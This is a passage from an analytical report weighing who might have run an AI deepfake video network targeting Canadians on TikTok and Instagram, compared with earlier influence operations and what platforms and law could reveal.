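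Fulde-Hardy tied the accounts to Spamouflage because their users shared the same video and hashtags, linked to one another's YouTube channels, and in some cases had taken part in earlier campaigns against the United States or the Philippines. The customer might not have needed to use a foreign-language website, since a related shop offered its pages in Chinese, Russian, Arabic and several other languages. Another shop sold four new Facebook accounts for 25 cents.

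Private companies can make government involvement harder to establish. Graphika's *Glass Onion* examines Chinese marketing and public relations firms that published clients' material on websites imitating real news outlets. The firms had contracts with organisations linked to the Chinese Communist Party, but Graphika could not determine whether those clients knew about the deception. A client might have ordered publicity and left the method to the firm.

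If investigators traced the deepfake network to a marketing firm in Shenzhen that also worked for a Chinese provincial propaganda department, that would suggest a government link. But the firm might have made the Canadian videos for another client or for itself, so investigators would still need to find a contract or payment for those videos.

Meta's investigation of another Chinese network shows how much a platform can find out about who runs one. The operators used a front company registered in London and tried to hire freelance writers in Central Asia, as well as people to record scripted videos in English. Meta nevertheless found links to a company called Xi'an Tianwendian Network Technology, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by TerraDaily. The network operated from nine to five, China time, with a dip at lunch. Those hours suggest paid staff, but staff could keep the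 same hours whether a government or a private client was paying.

### Two Russian cases

Russia also has a record of using Canadians, and the evidence in its best-known cases is more direct. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future has tracked CopyCop, a network of fake news websites, since 2024. In September 2025 the company reported that the network had created at least 200 new sites since March, including one called Alberta Separatist that promoted the province's independence.

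CopyCop's operators use language models to rewrite news stories with a political slant. In 2024, some of their instructions to the model were published in the articles by mistake. In one set, they told the model to treat Trump and Russia as good, and Joe Biden and the war in Ukraine as bad. This is unusually good evidence of intent. The deepfake operators could make the same mistake, since roughly half of their scripts seem to be machine-written and they must have given a model instructions. An instruction left in a caption by accident might show whether they asked for divisive content or just dramatic content.

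Investigators also have evidence linking CopyCop's funding to Russian military intelligence. Recorded Future identifies the network's operator as John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow. In 2024 *The Washington Post* described documents showing that an officer there had paid him. Dougan has denied working for the Russian government.

Tenet Media was a Tennessee company, co-founded by the Canadian commentator Lauren Chen, that published videos by popular right-wing commentators. In September 2024 the US Justice Department charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending the company nearly $10 million. Prosecutors said that a fictitious investor had concealed the source of the money, and several of the commentators said they had been deceived. RT responded to the allegations with jokes, and the Russian government denies interfering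 in other countries' elections.

The prosecutors counted about 2,000 videos with some 16 million views on YouTube. On average, each video got around 8,000 views and cost up to $5,000. The deepfake network averaged 6,900 plays per video without paying the people whose faces it used. The comparison is rough because YouTube and TikTok count views differently, but it shows why a sponsor might prefer to steal influencers' faces.

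Using stolen faces would also give the sponsor more secrecy, because it requires no contract with anyone on screen. Prosecutors could follow bank transfers and read messages between RT and Tenet because that scheme required contracts with real people.

Nothing published about the deepfake network suggests a Russian connection. Its quiet hours, 1 to 6 a.m. in Beijing, are 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. in Moscow, a poor fit for operators there. A Russian sponsor would probably have had to hire operators in Asia or eastern Siberia. Steel and colleagues also report no videos about Ukraine in their main findings, and Ukraine is the subject that most clearly connects CopyCop to Russia's interests.

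### Feeding both sides

Some governments do support both sides of a dispute, because they want to make it more bitter and don't need either side to win. In May 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used one Facebook page, Heart of Texas, to organise a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston. It used another, United Muslims of America, to organise a rally there at the same time. Real people turned up for both and shouted at each other across the street.

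Facebook removed a milder China-based operation in 2020. The network had 155 accounts, 11 pages, nine groups and six Instagram accounts, some with AI-generated faces. Most of it focused on Southeast Asia, but a small cluster posed as Americans and both supported and criticised Pete Buttigieg, Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as The Next Web (2020) reported from Graphika's research.

The other cases are less similar than they first appear:

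| Operation | Did it feed both sides? |
|---|---|
| Spamouflage against MPs, 2023 | No. It attacked politicians of every party and supported none of them |
| *Tariff Tirade*, 2025 | No. It opposed US tariffs throughout |
| CopyCop's Alberta site | No. It supported separation |
| Tenet Media | Mostly no. Its commentators leaned right, though prosecutors said the videos often served Russia's interest in dividing Americans |
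| Pro-China accounts in Canada's 2025 election | Partly. They praised Carney's stance on tariffs but stirred up anger about immigration |

The information about Canada's 2025 election comes from Graphika, quoted by The Bureau, a Canadian news site. It is the most relevant case in the table because the accounts supported a Canadian leader while also raising a grievance that could hurt the same leader. They still had a recognisable purpose. Graphika thought they promoted Carney's position to spread anti-American messages that served China's strategic goals.

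The Internet Research Agency kept its two Houston audiences on separate pages, while the deepfake network's Jikh account took both sides using the same face. A government that wanted to encourage both sides could have run the network carelessly, but the contradictions fit someone indifferent to politics at least as well.

### Who would gain from a quarrel?

At least three governments could see some benefit in a worse relationship between Canada and the United States, or in a weaker Canada:

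| Government | What it might gain | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| China | A divided Western alliance and a Canada more willing to trade with China | Attacks on Carney's government, and no reported praise of China |
| Russia | Strain inside NATO and less support for Ukraine | Posting hours, and no reported videos about Ukraine |
| United States | A weaker Canadian position in trade talks, or support for Trump's idea of a 51st state | Attacks on Trump, and operators outside North America |

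The case for a US government sponsor is the weakest. Such a sponsor could have hired operators in Asia, which would explain the location, but so could any other sponsor, including a private one in Canada.

The videos do not clearly serve China's interests. The Bureau describes how Chinese state media, diplomats and pro-China accounts promoted Prime Minister Carney's visit to Beijing in order to criticise the United States. Videos accusing him of ruining Canada would work against that effort. Beijing might want to pressure Carney as well as court him, and different agencies may have different priorities. But if both praise of Carney and attacks on him would help China, no video could count as evidence against Chinese involvement, and none can count for much in its favour.

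More fundamentally, motive can't show that any suspect was involved. China and Russia would have just as much interest in a quarrel between the United States and Canada even if one person with no government ties had made all 3,201 videos. Motive can help narrow the list of suspects, since it makes China a more plausible sponsor than, say, Portugal.

A foreign government might also have decided that it didn't need to do anything to worsen the quarrel. Canada and the United States were already imposing tariffs on billions of dollars of goods, and Trump was posting pictures of himself standing over Carney.

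A private operator looks more likely than any government to have run the network. Among governments, China is the most plausible sponsor, because the location clues fit it best and it has repeatedly targeted Canadians, including in two campaigns that used deepfakes of the same commentator. But the case for Beijing rests on motive and on clues that an account dealer could have left. Investigators have found no reused accounts, consistent message or payment of the kind that exposed the earlier campaigns.

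## What do similar AI influencer networks show?

The solved cases are a skewed sample, and unsolved networks may have more in common with the one MEO found. Three such networks came to light in the first half of 2026. They all operated mainly on TikTok and relied on AI-generated video, and nobody had publicly established who owned them when the findings came out.

### Hundreds of pro-Trump avatars

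*The New York Times* began tracking AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on TikTok in January 2026 and had found at least 304 accounts by April. The Star also published the Times article, under the title *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026). Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) found about a dozen more on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at the security company Alethea found nine on YouTube. Several accounts had over 35,000 followers, and some posts had over 500,000 views.

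The avatars were good-looking, and their posts were repetitive. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette in a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all said, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." All three videos had the same caption, including a missing space after a comma. At least 13 accounts used the same ungrammatical biography. Like the repeated typos in the Canadian network, this repetition is good evidence of a common source, though not necessarily of a single operator.

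Most of the accounts gave their location as the United States, but some captions spelled Trump's title "presidont". One avatar, whose content Trump reposted, had a heavy foreign accent in its first two videos and an American one the next day. The spelling suggests that the operator isn't a native English speaker, but that rules out very few countries. The accent is weaker evidence, since an operator can change a synthetic voice in the software's settings.

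TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and found "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that they belonged to spammers looking for engagement, and said it was removing them. TikTok can see login and device records that reporters can't, so its finding deserves some weight. But the company has an interest in reporting that the accounts belonged to spammers rather than foreign agents, and a contractor working for a political client could look like a spammer.

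In May, *Fervent and fake* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published in The Star, still described the operators as unknown. Nobody appears to have publicly identified them since. GRAIL's co-director, Daniel Schiff, told the agency that many such accounts were commercial, "using politics as a means rather than an end". One avatar's profile linked to a shop selling pro-Trump artwork for up to $500.

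Reporters identified the creator of a similar avatar, Emily Hart, although nothing published connects it to the 304 accounts. KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* describes the creator as a 22-year-old student from India. *AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel 'Digital Stolen Valor' Rise* (2026) reports that the student, whom *Wired* called Sam, was studying medicine and wanted extra income. The account gained more than 10,000 followers in about a month, and Sam estimated that adult subscriptions and pro-Trump clothing brought in a few thousand dollars a month (Moneywise). Sam also tried a left-leaning version, which attracted much less engagement.

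In Sam's case, someone on another continent made partisan videos to pay for university, which is a reason not to infer too much from such videos. The case also involved something for sale, which commercial avatars usually have and the Canadian deepfakes lacked.

### Soldiers who didn't exist

The threat intelligence company dotNex estimated that 110 TikTok accounts were posing as American soldiers, 77 as men and 33 as women. dotNex's *Influence Operations on TikTok During the Iran War* (2026) reports that the accounts published 52,138 posts and drew 3.9 million views, or about 74 per post. The Canadian network drew nearly six times as many plays with a sixteenth as many videos.

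The operators posted AI-generated scenes of military life with captions about missing birthdays and quiet nights at home. Some viewers noticed nonexistent ranks and duplicated name tapes on the uniforms. Others offered the soldiers support.

dotNex judged that the operation was foreign and likely linked to China, but it did not attribute the accounts to a state. It relied on several clues:

- **Chinese text.** The soundtrack label on one video was in Chinese, as was the preview text for several profiles.
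- **Chinese speech.** Viewers could hear it in the background of a video that has since disappeared.
- **A link.** One profile linked to a Chinese service for making AI characters.
- **An Indonesian caption.** Several accounts posted the same description of a volcanic eruption in Java, followed by US Army hashtags.

Websites often generate preview text in the visitor's language, so the Chinese previews may reflect the computer that captured them. The soundtrack label is better evidence because it probably came from the uploader's app, but it was in traditional characters, which fit Taiwan or Hong Kong better than mainland China. The caption points to Indonesia at least as much as to China, unless the operators copied it from someone else's video. Together, the clues make a foreign operator likely and a Chinese one plausible.

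The evidence of a political aim is weaker. dotNex thinks the operators wanted to normalise the war and suppress opposition to it. But the female soldiers looked distressed, an image dotNex traces to Iranian propaganda about psychological defeat, and that would be an odd way to build support. One caption included the words "texting Hello makes my day", which sounds more like an attempt to get replies.

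About 30% of the female-soldier accounts later sold products in English and Spanish. dotNex therefore said the accounts might belong to an account farm that sold or leased them to different clients. Almost all the accounts disappeared during the investigation, but dotNex could not tell whether TikTok had removed them or the operators had shut them down.

This case is the most similar of the three to the Canadian network, because both had Chinese traces and no obvious purpose. The strongest clue to the soldier accounts' purpose came from how some of them later changed. TikTok removed the Canadian network's accounts before anyone saw a similar change.

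### Calls to protest in Moldova

The Moldovan accounts had a much clearer political message. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* describes at least 25 accounts that began campaigning against President Maia Sandu and the ruling party in late February 2026. Their operators used AI mainly to generate videos of angry crowds, and urged people to join a demonstration on 25 March. Most accounts had the same or nearly the same profile picture, showing Moldova's coat of arms and the words "Moldovan sovereigntists".

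Some accounts made the videos and others amplified them. The early posts tagged real Moldovan influencers with pro-Russian views, several of whom shared or copied the calls to protest. The anonymous accounts would have reached far fewer people without these influencers. Three influencers accounted for about 90% of the 26.3 million likes, comments and other reactions that DFRLab counted across the accounts, although that total includes videos on other subjects.

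DFRLab placed the network in a pro-Russian milieu based on its long history of posts, which included nostalgia for the Soviet Union and attacks on the European Union. DFRLab didn't name an operator or give evidence of where the accounts were run from, and either a Moldovan volunteer or a contractor in Moscow could have posted the same videos.

The network also attacked Igor Dodon, the leader of Moldova's pro-Russian Socialists, but it did so by accusing him of secretly working with the ruling party. These videos therefore still supported the message that the government was illegitimate and had to go. In Canada, some deepfakes were about national collapse and others about a bright future, and no similar story connects them.

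After police and news organisations exposed the accounts, some posts became unavailable, and DFRLab did not know who had removed them. Nobody protested on 25 March, but the accounts kept posting. DFRLab suggested that the network might have used the date to test its ability to mobilise people. It might equally have made a serious attempt that failed, and an outside observer could not tell the difference.

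### Invented presenters and stolen faces

Avatars are common in political video networks. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' make up large network of German political videos* (2026) covers another example. The main advantage of avatars is that no real person can recognise their own face and complain. Stealing a face creates that risk and also gives investigators an original to compare with the fake.

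Stolen footage looks more realistic than AI avatars because most of it is real. AI put one fake soldier's rank badge on a seat belt, whereas in Ashley Hetherington's video it only had to redraw the mouth. In the Canadian network, TikTok also labelled avatars far more often than stolen footage, but an operator couldn't be sure whether it would label either. The *Times* found no AI labels on the avatar accounts it reviewed.

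The choice may also depend on what the operator wants from an audience. Sam could turn Emily Hart into a personality with loyal followers and paying subscribers. An account that tried this with Hetherington's face would risk the real Hetherington commenting on its posts. Stolen faces are better suited to videos that people watch once in a feed, which fits the Canadian accounts' tiny followings. This is weak evidence that their operators were not trying to build popular accounts.

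However, the format is weak evidence of who is responsible. *Pundit by Prompt*, a Graphika study by Sadek and Turner, found more than 300 accounts and channels featuring invented personas or deepfakes of public figures. The operators of the network aimed at Canadians also used both avatars and real faces.

### Could the network have been a trial?

The remaining explanation is that somebody was testing an automated system for making and posting videos, in which case the videos' subject might hardly matter. Such a test would probably start small. The operator would change one thing at a time, such as the face or the script, then compare the results and drop whatever did badly.

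Several of the other networks show signs of this. The *Times* found that one pro-Trump account changed its avatar's appearance six times over 37 videos. dotNex noticed that the female soldiers took over as the male soldiers wound down, and suggested that the men had been a test. Sam dropped the left-leaning avatar when it failed.

Canada also has a precedent in the Kirkland Lake bots, hundreds of X accounts that claimed in August 2024 to have attended a rally by Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *August 3 bot activity on X related to rally in Kirkland Lake* (2024) concluded that this was best understood as a "test-case or capacity-building exercise". It differed from the deepfake network in important ways:

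| | Kirkland Lake bots | Deepfake network |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | At least 437 | At least 293 |
| Start | Nearly all the accounts checked were under a week old | Grew from 3 active accounts to 157 in 90 days |
| Posts about Canada | 18% of a later sample | 84% |
| Mistakes | Posts cut off mid-sentence | Repeated typos and contradictory scripts |
| Reach | Trivial | 22.1 million plays |

The bots looked like a trial run because their posts were poorly done and covered almost any topic. The deepfake operators, by contrast, focused on one country and attracted an audience.

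The network's fast growth fits a trial at first, since a careful tester would start with three accounts and add more when the system worked. It is harder to see what someone could still be testing at 108 videos a day. A developer can check privately whether software can produce that many videos, and needs to publish them only to find out whether TikTok will catch them or people will watch. The operators could have learned a good deal about both from the first few hundred videos. By November the network looked more like a system in regular use.

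The recycled scripts fit better with the idea that the operators were testing what worked. They put the ultimatum story in 161 videos, which would let them compare presenters telling the same story. They also used one clip of Andrei Jikh for six scripts, which would let them compare scripts with the same presenter. But someone in a hurry would reuse material in the same way. A real comparison of presenters would also need similar accounts and posting times, or the operators couldn't tell whether the presenter, the account or the posting time had made the difference.

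**Opposing messages** are ambiguous too. Operators might try both optimism and despair to see which gets more views, but they would probably then favour whichever did better. Jikh's contradictory reels appeared in late October, 11 weeks after the network started. Perhaps both messages did well, or the operators weren't tracking views.

A trial also doesn't fully explain the network, because people usually test a system to use it for something. The operators might have planned to sell the software, find a political client or farm social media accounts. Only a hobbyist or a curious developer would have no further purpose.

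That possibility is more realistic than it used to be. Mohit Rajhans, the technology expert Serapio interviewed, said a 15-year-old or a 55-year-old could now make such videos and cause chaos simply because they can. Fake text was already easy to generate in 2024, when Canadian researchers asked five free chatbots to invent first-person accounts of attending politicians' rallies and four did.

Video has also become cheap. Zuhair Lakhani co-founded Doublespeed, a start-up that runs synthetic influencers from banks of smartphones. He told the *Times* that each pro-Trump avatar post probably cost $1 to $3 to make. At that price, all 3,201 videos in the Canadian network would have cost about $3,200 to $9,600. Redrawing a real person's lips may cost more or less than generating an avatar, but the total would still be a small fraction of the nearly $10 million that US prosecutors say two RT employees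 sent to Tenet Media.

Low costs make motive much harder to infer. Anyone who spends $5,000 on a video wants something in return, so an expensive campaign is evidence of a sponsor. A network that costs less than a used car could belong to a government, a marketing firm or a student. Its size is therefore weak evidence of how much money or determination was behind it.

But at 108 videos a day, the same prices come to roughly $3,200 to $9,700 a month, which is a lot to spend on a hobby unless the operators ran free software on their own computers. Clients may be willing to pay for this work. Lakhani said Doublespeed had turned down work from Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties, but many other companies were taking such contracts, he said. Lakhani sells a similar service and has reason to talk up demand, but a paying client would explain the later expansion better than curiosity would.

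The network may well have begun as a trial, but a trial alone doesn't explain its last few weeks well. MEO's researchers could test this further because they have the date and play count of every video they collected. If the operators moved from avatars to stolen faces after TikTok started labelling the avatars, or dropped scripts that few people watched, they were probably learning from the results.

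## Who could identify the operators, and what have they said?

TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram, are best placed to find out who ran the network, because their records contain much more than a visitor to the accounts could see. Neither company is known to have named an operator.

### What the platforms can see

Whenever someone opens TikTok or Instagram, the app sends the company their IP address and details of their phone or computer. The company also has the phone number or email address used to register the account, and payment details if the account has bought ads or received money. Platforms usually keep some records of removed accounts so they can recognise people who come back.

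| Record | What it could establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Login addresses | Location | A VPN can show the wrong country |
| Devices | Whether one operator controlled many accounts | Several customers may rent the same bank of phones |
| Phone numbers and emails | Operator, if the number belongs to a real person or company | Operators can rent numbers and use temporary inboxes |
| Payments | Operator, and occasionally sponsor | This network may never have paid or received anything |
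| Links to removed accounts | Operator, and sponsor if investigators have already tied the old accounts to one | One dealer may have supplied both sets of accounts |

These records could show whether the operators bought the accounts. For example, if someone opened an account on a phone in Dhaka in June and every login from August came from an office in Shenzhen, the platform would see the handover and could date it. Fulde-Hardy, who lacked such records, could trace Spamouflage's account seller only through leftover advertising.

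TikTok could also search by device instead of by caption, which might turn up accounts on other subjects that Steel and colleagues could not find. If there were hundreds of them, the network would look like one customer's order from a video business, or one of a firm's several projects.

The researchers suggested that the network may have been building audiences for later use, testing a tool or service, or influencing Canadians for a paying client, according to CityNews. Platform records could help test the first two explanations. A string of accounts passing to new owners would point to account farming, and a long series of failed uploads from one computer would suggest someone was debugging software. A client's payment would be much harder to find because it would probably go directly to the operators, leaving TikTok with no record of it.

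### TikTok's takedown

All 293 accounts were active on 11 November. MEO published its findings the next day, and CityNews posted the Canadian Press story about them at 2:11 p.m. CTV News reported at 11:33 a.m. on 13 November that TikTok had taken accounts down.

CTV News' summary links the accounts to a network that was using deepfakes to spread divisive falsehoods in Canada. It doesn't name a country, call the network a covert influence operation, or give the number of accounts. TikTok may have removed only the 257 accounts that MEO found, or it may have used its own records to find more.

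The timing suggests that publicity prompted the removals. TikTok could confirm within a day that the accounts were fake, but it probably couldn't work out who owned them that quickly unless it was already investigating.

TikTok can remove an account without knowing who runs it. The company told a House of Commons committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that it bans misinformation that may cause significant harm "regardless of intent" and removes accounts that break its rules on deceptive behaviour. The deepfakes could have broken both rules whether a student or a government made them, so the takedown is evidence that the accounts were deceptive but not that they had a political motive.

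*TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reported on 14 July that TikTok would test ways to detect accounts posting AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine. The network's first deepfakes went up 24 days later, and its accounts were still running in November. The test may not have covered Canada, or it may have relied on signs of AI that stolen footage mostly lacks, since TikTok's labels missed nearly all of those videos too.

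TikTok's periodic reports on covert influence operations could reveal more than its announcement. An entry usually says where TikTok thinks a network operated from, which audience it targeted, and how many accounts and followers it had. If TikTok listed the deepfake network there, it would be claiming to have found an attempt to manipulate public debate. It would probably name a country, but it might not name the operator. If TikTok left the network out, it may have decided the accounts were spam, as it did with the 304 pro-Trump avatars, or it may not have finished investigating.

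Readers might reasonably be cautious about either result, because TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese and has an interest in how people see China's role in a case like this. But TikTok has publicly attributed networks to operators in China before, so it wouldn't necessarily hide such a finding.

### Meta and the Instagram accounts

Meta doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the 36 Instagram accounts, which include the ones that copied Ashley Hetherington and Andrei Jikh. It is unclear whether the accounts are still online. They were only an eighth of the network's 293 accounts, but if the same people ran the accounts on both platforms, Meta may have enough information to identify the operators of the whole network.

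An earlier case aimed at Canadians shows what Meta can add. DFRLab's *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024) described fake accounts that promoted a supposed nonprofit called United Citizens for Canada. The researchers found at least 50 accounts on Facebook, 18 on Instagram and more than 100 on X. Many had AI-generated profile pictures and posted identical or similar comments. This was good evidence of coordination, but it didn't show who ran the accounts.

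Two months later, in its threat report for the first quarter of 2024, Meta linked the activity to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. Meta had removed 510 Facebook accounts, about ten times as many as the outside researchers had found, and 32 Instagram accounts. In June *The New York Times*, citing officials and documents, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign. The ministry denied it.

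In that case, outside researchers found the network, Meta identified the operator, and journalists reported who the sponsor was. Nobody could have completed all three steps from the public posts alone. If Meta took as long with the deepfake network, it would publish its findings in mid-January 2027, but it might decide that 36 small accounts don't merit a public report.

### Canada's agencies

The Canadian Press story of 12 November includes no comment from a minister, a security agency, TikTok or Meta. But it appeared on the day MEO published, so we can infer little from this about what the agencies know or have said since.

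Three federal bodies could help identify the operators. RRM Canada, the foreign ministry's disinformation unit, is the most likely to comment. Serapio reports that the government has increased its funding. The law bars the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic spy agency, from targeting Canadians or anyone in Canada, but that would not be an obstacle if the operators are abroad. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) can investigate covert or deceptive foreign activity that harms Canada's interests.

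RRM Canada can act while a campaign is still under way. Global Affairs Canada blamed Beijing for the second Spamouflage campaign while fake accounts were still targeting ten Mandarin-speaking people in Canada. But investigators already knew a lot about Spamouflage, and they would have to start almost from scratch with the deepfake network unless TikTok's or Meta's records tie it to an older operation.

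A lack of government attribution would be hard to interpret. If the agencies concluded that a content farm in Vietnam had made the videos for money, they might see no reason to announce it, since catching spammers is not really their job. They might also stay quiet if they suspected a foreign government, either to protect their sources or because they weren't yet sure.

### The call for platform data

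MEO's researchers have argued for years that people outside the companies need better data. MEO's director, Aengus Bridgman, a co-author of *Stolen Faces*, called platforms' lack of transparency about manipulation campaigns "unacceptable" during the 2025 federal election, according to Research Money's *Beware of rampant and disguised misinformation on social media platforms*. After investigating the Kirkland Lake bots, the Canadian Digital Media Research Network called for researchers and journalists to have independent, high-quality access to data. It also noted that few Canadians consider such access a necessary part of the response.

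Lavigne and colleagues' work on scam ads shows how little evidence outsiders may have. They traced 11 of the 14 websites behind the ads to California, but only because the sites used Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for their owners, so the result is almost no help in locating the owners. Several sites showed fake news only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses and something harmless to everyone else, so a researcher abroad could have visited one and seen nothing wrong. Meta, by contrast, sold the ads and would have had some record of how the advertisers paid.

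Even with access to platform data, researchers might not be able to name anyone. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, but it also requires them to protect personal information. A Canadian version might let MEO see how many accounts shared a device, with the device's details disguised. That could settle whether one team ran the network, and knowing the country of each login would greatly improve the evidence on where the operators were. The company would probably not share names or phone numbers.

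### Could Canadian law force an answer?

Serapio lists two pieces of legislation among the federal government's steps against deepfakes and disinformation. The Strong and Free Elections Act received royal assent in June 2026, two months before the network appeared. The Safe Social Media Act was still before a committee in mid-November, so it could not yet require anything of TikTok or Meta.

It is unclear whether either measure could compel a platform to disclose who ran a network, and neither seems clearly suited to this case. Federal election law mainly covers federal elections, and there was none that autumn. The votes in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia took place under provincial law, and most of the network's plays came from videos about the trade war.

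The Safe Social Media Act could matter more for future networks, depending on what Parliament passes. An earlier federal online harms bill, C-63, would have let a new commission accredit researchers to receive platform data, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. A similar provision would give MEO much of what it wants. But to reveal the operators, the law would also need to let a regulator demand account records and either publish what they showed or pass them to someone who could.

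The people whose faces the operators stole may have a more direct way to identify them. US copyright law allows the owner of copied material to seek a subpoena requiring a hosting company to identify the alleged copier. Hetherington could try this with Instagram, since Raven used 21 seconds of her video. In Canada, Cole Bennett could ask a court for a Norwich order, which requires a third party to hand over information about a suspected wrongdoer. Either might produce an email address, a phone number and some login records. If the operators bought the account, though, those details could lead to a dealer instead of to them.

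### What disappears with the accounts

The takedown stopped people from seeing the videos on TikTok, but it also removed most of the public evidence. Nobody can now watch the 257 TikTok accounts to see whether they are sold or change subject, and other researchers can no longer search them for operators' mistakes that MEO overlooked.

MEO still has the data it collected up to 4 November, and it has published copies of Raven's reel and the Jikh reels. But if the network kept posting about 100 videos a day, it posted roughly 800 more between 5 and 12 November. Unless someone saved them, there is no public record of what the network did just after the US midterms, when operators interested only in those elections might have stopped or changed subject.

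The researchers have run into this problem before. By the time the Canadian Digital Media Research Network published its findings on the Kirkland Lake bots, 98% of the 300 accounts that people had captured in screenshots were gone. TikTok could make up for some of the loss by giving researchers an archive of the removed videos with their posting times, and by saying how many accounts shared devices. It could do both without publishing anyone's name.

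The operators may also come back. Lavigne and colleagues found that during the 2025 election, Meta had removed 41% of the fraudulent pages they identified by the morning of 24 April, and 55% by the end of that day. The scammers often reposted removed material, including deepfakes of Mark Carney, with slight changes. If the people behind the deepfake network do the same, their old titles, scripts and typos could help researchers recognise them, and this time researchers could monitor the accounts from the start.
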